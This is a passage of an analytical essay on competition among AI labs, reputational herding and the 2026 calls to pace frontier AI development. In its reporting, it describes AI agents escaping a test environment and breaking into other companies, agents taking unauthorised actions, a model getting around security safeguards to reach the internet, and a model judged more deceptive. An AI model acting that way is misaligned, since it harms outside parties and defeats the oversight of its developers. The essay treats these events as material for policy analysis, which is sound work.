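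Financial differences could explain most of this disagreement, since Zuckerberg and Pichai run companies with enormous advertising profits and Anthropic has no such profits to fall back on. None of these leaders said that being wrong alone would be worse than being wrong together. Pichai's comment that everyone would suffer comes closest, but it is only a plausible forecast.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, estimates that competition alone could push AI investment to about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society. It models AI companies in a contest where a few winners take most of the revenue, using figures from company accounts and disclosed deals. The estimate rises to about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that cheaper AI attracts fewer extra sales.

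A simpler contest with invented numbers shows why this happens. Two companies compete for revenue of 100, and each one's share of the revenue equals its share of the spending. If both spend 10, each gets 50 and keeps 40 after its spending. If one doubles its spending to 20, it gets 67 and keeps 47, while the other keeps only 23. The other then has to respond, and the two keep adjusting until both spend 25, when neither can gain by changing. Each still gets 50 but now keeps only 25.

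In the BIS model, the boom is also more fragile because companies rush to commit money for a head start before they know how productive the technology will be. Borrowing adds to the fragility, as do circular deals in which companies take stakes in one another, like those between cloud companies and labs. If revenue disappoints, indebted companies have to sell specialised chips when few others want them, and one company's failure can spread to its partners.

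The BIS estimate supports the payoff-race explanation, and heavy spending by every lab is poor evidence of herding. Fear of losing reputation might add to the excess spending, but nothing in the model implies that it must.

Companies may also misjudge what their rivals are doing. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* describes an experiment by Zoë Cullen and colleagues with about 3,000 Italian firms. On average, the firms underestimated the share of competitors using AI or robotics by 24.6 percentage points. The researchers then gave a random half the true figures for similar firms. This led the informed half to plan more use of robotics but hardly changed their plans for AI.

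These firms use AI and do not build it, so the size of their mistake is not evidence of how well labs know their rivals. An information cascade should be strongest where people's own information is poor, and the firms presumably knew less about AI than about robots, a familiar technology in Italian factories. Yet news about their peers affected their plans for AI less than their plans for robots. This may be because about half of them already planned to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. They may also have seen a rival's experiment with an unproven technology as weak evidence that it was worth adopting.

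### Google's caution before ChatGPT

Google held back in the AI boom itself. In 2021 it presented LaMDA, a conversational system, but gave the public very little access. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two researchers who had built Google's chatbots, left that year and founded Character.AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

Two weeks later, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told a staff meeting that wrong answers carried much more "reputational risk" for Google than for a start-up, so it had to move more conservatively, CNBC reported. This was a conventional view for a large company at the time. That November, Meta had withdrawn the public demo of its science model Galactica after three days of complaints that it made things up.

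ChatGPT's success made holding back look less prudent. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Bard's promotional material contained a factual mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which was backing OpenAI, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

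Sharing the blame could explain why Google avoided releasing an embarrassing product while its large peers did the same, and why it hurried once a rival had shown that users would forgive mistakes. But ChatGPT also threatened Google's search business, which was reason enough to hurry, so we can't use this episode to separate the effect of reputation from that of profit.

The delay hurt Google, but the company recovered. It lost its early lead with the public, and in 2024 it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer and De Freitas back. Pichai kept his job, and Google DeepMind is still a frontier lab. A company with less money might not have recovered. Google had also delayed only a product, over errors and offensive answers, while its research continued. A lab that stopped training more capable models would fall behind and could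 not catch up by releasing something it already had.

### Losing money and endangering outsiders

Fund managers who joined the dot-com boom too late lost their clients' money. A lab leader who builds too fast could also lose investors' money, by buying more computing than customers will pay for, and could expose people who never invested in the company to a serious accident. When executives compare the risks of spending too little and too much, they usually consider only the financial losses.

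Suppose a lab spends an extra $100 billion with even odds of earning $250 billion or nothing. On average it gains $25 billion, so its investors should approve. If the extra speed also adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs outsiders $5 trillion, the expected harm to them is $50 billion, and the world as a whole loses $25 billion on average. The numbers are invented, but an investment can be sound for shareholders and still do more harm than good overall.

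If AI revenue disappoints, a company could also waste billions on harmless systems, making the financial error without the safety error. A crash in AI shares would then vindicate people who had warned about prices, as the crash of 2000 vindicated Dye. But neither a crash nor strong profits would show whether those who warned about dangerous AI were right. A crash might still slow the labs by cutting off their funding, although their leaders would learn nothing from it about how dangerous the next model was.

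## Do AI lab leaders doubt the pace, and what made them say so?

Reputational herding can explain the labs' common pace only if their leaders privately think they should slow down but don't. Worry about AI isn't enough, because a worried leader may still sincerely believe in continuing. Leaders' private remarks to colleagues would be the best evidence of their doubts, but few have become public. Most of the evidence comes from public statements, which were frequent between June and September 2026, and from what the companies did during those months.

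### From Anthropic's call to a resignation

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors with little human oversight, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*.

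By mid-July, other leaders were asking for outside checks. On 14 July, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body, overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). Musk and Satya Nadella publicly endorsed the proposal (Benzinga, *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*), and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

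On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", Semafor reported.

Employees of several labs published their joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a week later, on 28 July. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to back international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They gave the payoff-race explanation and didn't mention reputation. That omission is weak evidence against reputational herding, because people seldom volunteer that they are afraid of looking foolish.

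The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total rose to 1,224 by the next day and later to 1,386. Besides Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the signatories included Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, seem to have signed after the first day. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg are not among the senior names the site lists first, although Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

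Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories, 267 people, gave their employer but withheld their names. Some may just have wanted privacy. Others may have expected trouble at work or with future employers. If so, their anonymity is the closest thing in this episode to direct evidence that doubters consider who will see what they say. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, which should have made signing safer for their staff.

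Most employees didn't sign the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Those headcounts come from LinkedIn and include many people who aren't researchers, and Mowshowitz thought a much larger share of the best-known people had signed.

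Mowshowitz also praised the wording for letting people sign without agreeing that anyone should slow down yet. That made the list longer, but it also made the list weaker evidence that the signatories doubted the pace. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, accused the signatories of "softpedaling".

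John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said one reason he signed was to help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This matters for herding because a leader who privately wants to slow down gains little from having rivals who want the same unless each knows that the others do.

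The companies meanwhile kept releasing models. In mid-August, Musk said that SpaceXAI's next model, Grok 4.7, would arrive within three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

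On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, announced he was leaving. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that Coxon was alarmed by what he had seen in three years at the lab.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Axios reported that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but believed the company was "trying its best". Hubinger stayed while Coxon left, so they seem to have disagreed about working at a lab that kept going, despite what seem to be similar views about the danger. We therefore can't infer from a high estimate of the risk alone whether someone thinks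 the lab should slow down.

### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) at 10 a.m. Eastern time that Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the July break-in had shown how a group of agents could attack targets without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

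Amodei described this as a change of mind. He wrote that the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. If his account is accurate, he was not hiding a wish to slow down in 2023, and herding can't explain why Anthropic kept up with its rivals that year. He had already said at Davos in January 2026 that he would prefer a slower pace, so the period in which he wanted to slow down but still kept up with rivals may have lasted months rather than years.

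An hour after the essay appeared, Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. He did stay out of those in the summer of 2026, but in March 2023 he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause and launched xAI within months. Berkowitz also reports that Anthropic is a major customer of the data centers owned by Musk's company.

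Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, as Amodei had just done. But only days earlier, the New York legislator Alex Bores had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but in essays of 2021 and 2024 he wrote about how much good AI could do, according to Platformer.

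Hassabis, by then chairman of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, posted at 7 p.m. that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct." In January he had said that a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed. Amodei was proposing coordination among companies in democratic countries as well as a wider agreement. If Hassabis meant to endorse the coordination among companies too, he had loosened his condition, although slowing somewhat is a smaller step than the pause he was discussing in January.

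### The case against slowing together

Zuckerberg answered on Tuesday, 15 September, arguing that labs already have good reasons to make their models safe, because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his example that Meta had held back its Muse agent because of safety worries, without first asking other labs to do the same. He also mentioned the "significant liability" that companies face, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), and wrote that every lab can set its own pace. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he made a similar case later that month.

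His example shows that a company can hold something back without waiting for its rivals. The argument about customers works for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that buys the wrong thing. It is much weaker for the July break-in, because the OpenAI agents were taking an internal test and the victims were other companies. Liability could make a lab pay for such damage, but only up to what the lab can afford. Delaying a consumer product also does not necessarily slow the research behind it, as Google's caution before ChatGPT showed.

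Zuckerberg also warned in August against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI, Fortune (2026) reported. A shared limit on speed could concentrate control in this way if it protected whoever was ahead. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya likewise complained that Amodei's essay would concentrate power in Anthropic.

Sincere belief explains Zuckerberg's dissent from other AI lab leaders at least as well as the fact that nobody can fire him. He has long doubted the dangers of AI. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* recounts that he told Musk in 2014 that talk of dangerous superintelligence didn't make much sense, and that he missed the chance to buy DeepMind partly because Legg and Hassabis thought he didn't share their ethical concerns.

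Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that a company that finds a product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Nvidia sells chips to the labs, which gives him a financial interest in their pace but doesn't make him wrong. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made a geopolitical argument against pausing: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

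Amodei gives the humanitarian case for speed in his own essay. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, many people would die because of a year's delay. At the conference where Huang spoke, Amodei responded to this argument by saying that companies were using perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the value that existing AI could provide. Many benefits could therefore keep coming while companies developed the newest models more slowly. This would help less if the cures need models that nobody has built yet.

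### Why did they speak on the same day?

In Rajan's model, a shock that hits all banks gives bankers cover to admit their bad loans. If the model also applies to AI labs, which is an inference, the July break-in would be the shock and the 12 September call for pacing would be the kind of admission the model predicts.

But the break-in was one company's accident, and rivals could have blamed OpenAI and carried on. Amodei argued that this would be a mistake and that every lab should "act as if OAI-HF [the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident] had happened to them". Three days later he said it was tempting to call a competitor unsafe, but more responsible for a company to examine its own record. Whatever his motives, he was encouraging people to see one lab's failure as every lab's. If boards and investors accepted that, they would be less likely to think that a leader who slowed down had a problem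 of their own.

The dates fit this explanation less well. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and the four leaders did not act together until 53 days after the disclosure. Coxon had resigned only four days earlier. The leaders probably learned little about the danger from the resignation, since Hubinger and many of his colleagues already shared Coxon's fears, but it brought those fears to public attention. If the resignation prompted the leaders to speak, publicity may have mattered more than information, as the herding explanation would predict.

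But the leaders were also receiving new technical information. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. The group METR had published its investigation of the break-in less than two weeks earlier. Amodei said he had changed his mind over several months because of what he had learned, and Altman spoke of weeks of internal discussion. New evidence could explain why several leaders reached the same view by September, but not so easily why they expressed it within nine hours of each other, or why Musk went from promising the best model in the world to endorsing a slowdown within a month.

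Political pressure may also explain the timing. In early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Members of Congress were urging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI, and the midterm elections were less than eight weeks away. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. But the same day, an Anthropic executive asked for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for such a law, unless it expected the rules to burden its rivals more.

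The leaders had also been in contact. On 11 September, Fortune's editor asked Altman why he didn't meet with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a plan. "I think that will happen," he said, and he declined to "pre-announce private discussions". Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, also cites a Bloomberg report that Altman told staff that week that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with other labs, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree. Altman's promise about evaluators, two and a half hours after Amodei's, is easier to understand if he had already considered the idea. Hassabis's remark about unfinished details suggests that the leaders had not agreed on a text.

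Prior contact does not rule out reputational herding. A leader afraid to speak alone would have good reason to find out first whether others would join in. Players in an assurance game might also move from racing to restraint this way. Contact helps explain how the leaders managed to speak together, but not why none of them had slowed down earlier.

Each explanation probably accounts for part of what happened. Better records could show how much.

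| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A common shock gave leaders cover | Leaders already wanted to slow down in the spring, and discussed how investors would react if they did so alone | Leaders thought the pace was right until the summer |
| New evidence changed their minds | Internal risk estimates rose over the summer, most at the labs that had learned most | Estimates barely moved between June and September |
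| Legislators pressed them | Drafts focused on Congress, and interest in pacing faded after the elections | Companies accepted costly limits after the elections |
| They arranged it beforehand | Leaders shared drafts or agreed on a date before 12 September | Rivals learned of the essay when everyone else did |

Even with complete records, growing worry and Coxon's resignation would sometimes both explain why a leader spoke. A leader might have grown more worried over the summer and still have waited for the resignation before saying so.

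### How much doubt does an endorsement show?

A leader with no private doubts about the pace could still endorse a joint slowdown. The endorsement costs the lab money only if the slowdown happens, and then rivals lose time too. Suppose, for illustration, that slowing alone would cost a lab $20 billion and slowing together would cost it $5 billion. If an endorsement raises the chance of an agreement by 10 percentage points, its expected cost is $0.5 billion, a fortieth of the cost of slowing alone. The endorsement may also please legislators and worried employees, and a lab that is ahead might profit from a common limit.

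We can also estimate how far an endorsement should change the mind of an observer who initially sees an even chance that a leader privately doubts the pace. The numbers in the second and third columns below are again invented, and the last column is calculated from them.

| What the leader does | Share of doubters who would do it | Share of leaders without doubts who would do it | Chance that this leader doubts the pace |
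|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a joint slowdown first | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Endorses it after rivals have | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Slows down alone | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| Does not slow down alone | 80% | 98% | 45% |

On these numbers, the later endorsements on 12 September add very little evidence of doubt, because silence would have looked bad by then. Amodei's essay is somewhat better evidence, since he could not be sure how rivals would respond. As the last row shows, if most doubters also keep going, carrying on is only weak evidence that a leader has no doubts. This weakens the critics' argument that leaders who really wanted to slow down would just do it.

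What Altman reportedly told his staff should count for a little more than his post, since he wasn't addressing the public. But the account comes from anonymous sources, and the head of such a closely watched company must expect his words to leak. In his Fortune interview, he went beyond a general endorsement, saying that he didn't think OpenAI could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on safety and that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra eight days before. His concern was with the more powerful models OpenAI had not released, so the release doesn't strictly contradict what he said, but someone who read only the interview would think the company more cautious than someone who also knew about the release.

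Coxon gave up his job, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than any of the leaders' statements. His resignation shows that at least one person inside a lab thought the lab was moving too fast, but he wasn't running the company and had no board to satisfy.

There is good evidence that the leaders are worried, but the evidence that they doubt the pace is uneven. By September, Amodei and Altman had each given specific reasons for thinking their own industry was moving too fast. Hassabis had been saying since January that he would like a slower pace, but always with conditions. Musk gave no reasons in his three-word post, and his record since 2023 makes it hard to infer much from his support. Late that Saturday night, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

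## What happens when one AI lab slows down alone?

OpenAI and Anthropic had already done what Sacks was asking for on a small scale. Each had held back some of its work in the spring or summer without waiting for the government, and each did so again in the autumn. These delays mostly lasted weeks, and neither company stopped developing stronger models. The delays are still the most direct evidence of what a lab loses by slowing down alone.

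### The delays of 2026

In April Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Other customers waited until 9 June for Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. By August OpenAI was also giving some models to selected partners first.

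OpenAI's first delay followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when the statement appeared.

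OpenAI had a second reason to pause. On 7 August it had concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to count as a "Critical" risk under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safety thresholds. The policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An earlier promise like this may protect a leader's reputation somewhat, since outsiders can attribute the delay to the rule instead of to timid leadership or stuck researchers. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

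Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 1 September it disclosed that it had paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, after its agents had also taken unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by then. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams had stopped developing new features.

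So the two labs were probably holding back some training at the same time, and the public heard about it only later. Both had practical reasons to pause, whoever was watching. They needed time to repair the environments in which their agents had misbehaved, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and stricter rules. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence for herding than they first seem, even though a secret slowdown makes little sense in a payoff race.

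*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited a few weeks longer for a new model. Anthropic did not wait for OpenAI and had released Claude Fable 5.2 by then.

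Anthropic's last and largest delay was to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and better secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He also said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. Separately, the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

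Amodei said no accident prompted this delay, so it is a better test of unilateral restraint than the summer pauses. But it followed months of incidents across the industry, which gave investors plenty of reasons to see it as caution. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay also came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised a record $81 billion. A leader worried about investors might well prefer to announce a delay after those investors had bought their shares, though the timing could be a coincidence.

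On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Because these proposals are for everyone, OpenAI gave up much less by making them than it would have with a matching delay.

### How much time does a short delay buy?

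Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead.

The training delay may postpone dangerous AI by far less. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

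The group used a model of AI *takeoff*, the period in which AI systems increasingly speed up AI research. The model projects when AI will reach milestones such as fully automating that research, and how much a given policy would delay them. The estimate is so low mainly because only one pretraining run stops, while researchers continue their experiments with help from existing models.

A simple calculation shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days. If the next model would make research 6 per cent faster than the current one, going without it for 42 days loses 6 per cent of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. The 6 per cent is invented, and the group's model is far more complicated, but in both cases a delay matters little if the missing model would have been only slightly more useful.

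The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. The table gives estimates from the same group, including one for a proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) to limit the share of computing that labs use to make models more capable.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
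| A 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| A 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

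*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest takeoff model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Any mistake in the model would affect both results, so this isn't an independent check. Lifland also stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment. If only Anthropic waited, a rival could reach the same milestones first.

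A delay can also have benefits that this model doesn't measure. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, its next AI model will be safer even if it arrives only slightly later. But the low estimate makes Amodei's description of the delay as a large sacrifice less convincing. If research continues during the delay, the model that Anthropic starts training in January can use what its researchers learn, so the company may lose much less than six weeks of progress.

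One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had lost anything, since it might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that presenting a normal gap as a pause would be so egregious that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose it. Outsiders could tell whether the pause was real if they could see Anthropic's original training schedule.

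### Does a good example spread?

A delay that buys only days could still be worthwhile if it led other labs to become more careful. Amodei has long argued that it would, through a process he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

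A lab that refuses to adopt a safeguard looks worse once its peers have adopted it. This resembles reputational herding, except that the audience rewards caution. The comparison is an inference.

Some events in 2026 fit Amodei's account. OpenAI and Anthropic both built systems that monitor for dangerous behaviour during training and can stop it, and both asked METR for an outside review of their incidents. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow so much that customers left. Altman's September promise on evaluators, made hours after Amodei's, also fits.

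Employees also seem to have had some influence. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave unless there was a pause. Chuck Prince had argued the opposite about Citigroup, that he would lose staff if he held back. If Freedman is right, a lab whose researchers are frightened enough may lose more of them by keeping pace than by slowing down.

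But none of this shows that one lab's example caused another's restraint. Both labs had suffered similar accidents within weeks of each other, and each would have needed better monitoring whatever the other did. Amodei's evidence about recruits comes from his own recollection, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves its rivals. In August, OpenAI also announced its pause before the company with the more cautious reputation did.

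Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but objects to the strategy as a whole. He argues that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, so it encourages rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate. Amodei concedes part of the objection, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to push for the lead.

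Mowshowitz has a smaller worry that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for. Other companies may then overestimate how much those things matter to recruits. That would resemble an information cascade based on polite answers, though he thinks the effects are usually good.

Amodei's argument seems most convincing for practices that require a lab to give up little compared with what it gains in recruits or trust. Rivals can copy a monitoring tool or a promise to admit evaluators without falling far behind. But a rival that copies a long halt in training loses time, and it may take the lead if it keeps training instead. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't.

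### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic gave a much bleaker account of unilateral restraint earlier in the year. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that promise. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted by PC Gamer), and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

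According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, the new version commits Anthropic to delay only if its leadership judges both that the company is ahead in the race and that the danger is material. It would delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. But the old promise was less absolute than many critics implied. From 2024, the policy had allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

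Anthropic's February argument has much the same conclusion as Polborn's model of dangerous technologies. But it is hard to reconcile with the Race to the Top, in which careful labs lead the others to improve. Both could be true of different practices, since labs might copy safeguards that take little effort but not long pauses.

Other labs' policies also refer to their competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so, publicly announce that it is relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the rival. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules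 post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, first published in February 2025, depends on rivals less explicitly. Its test for the most serious risks is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already gave people the same dangerous ability, Meta's model would be less likely to meet that test.

Clauses that let a lab lower its safeguards to match a rival's can spread one lab's carelessness to the others. Suppose we could score safeguards in whole numbers from 0 to 10, two labs are at 10, and a third releases a dangerous model at 4. If the first two may match it, all three can end up at 4. If they had to stay more protective than the third, as OpenAI requires of itself, they could drop only to 5. But the prospect of rivals lowering their standards too might deter a careless lab that fears their models.

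In an assurance game, a conditional commitment helps when a lab promises to hold back if its rival does. A lab that instead promises to loosen its safeguards if a rival does gives the rival a reason not to go first, but no reason to expect restraint in return for its own.

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind came closer to promising restraint if rivals joined in. In the February 2025 version, which it revised again that September, the company wrote that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant lab adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This suggests that Google DeepMind would do more if its rivals did. But "might" leaves the company free to decide later, so a rival couldn't safely rely on it to follow.

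Anthropic's September statement that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" has the same weakness, because the company didn't say what it would stop doing, or when, if the other labs agreed to slow down. OpenAI's pause at the Critical threshold shows that a more definite promise can lead a lab to act. The company had said in advance what would make it stop, and when that seemed to have happened, it stopped some of its work.

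### Has slowing alone cost as much as leaders say?

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing power on top of the work being monitored. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company that raises tens of billions. The lost research time presumably cost far more, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

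Neither lab seems to have lost its position, though, as the table shows.

| Delay | What the lab gave up | Where it stood afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April to June | General sales of its strongest model | Fable 5 topped every major benchmark on release |
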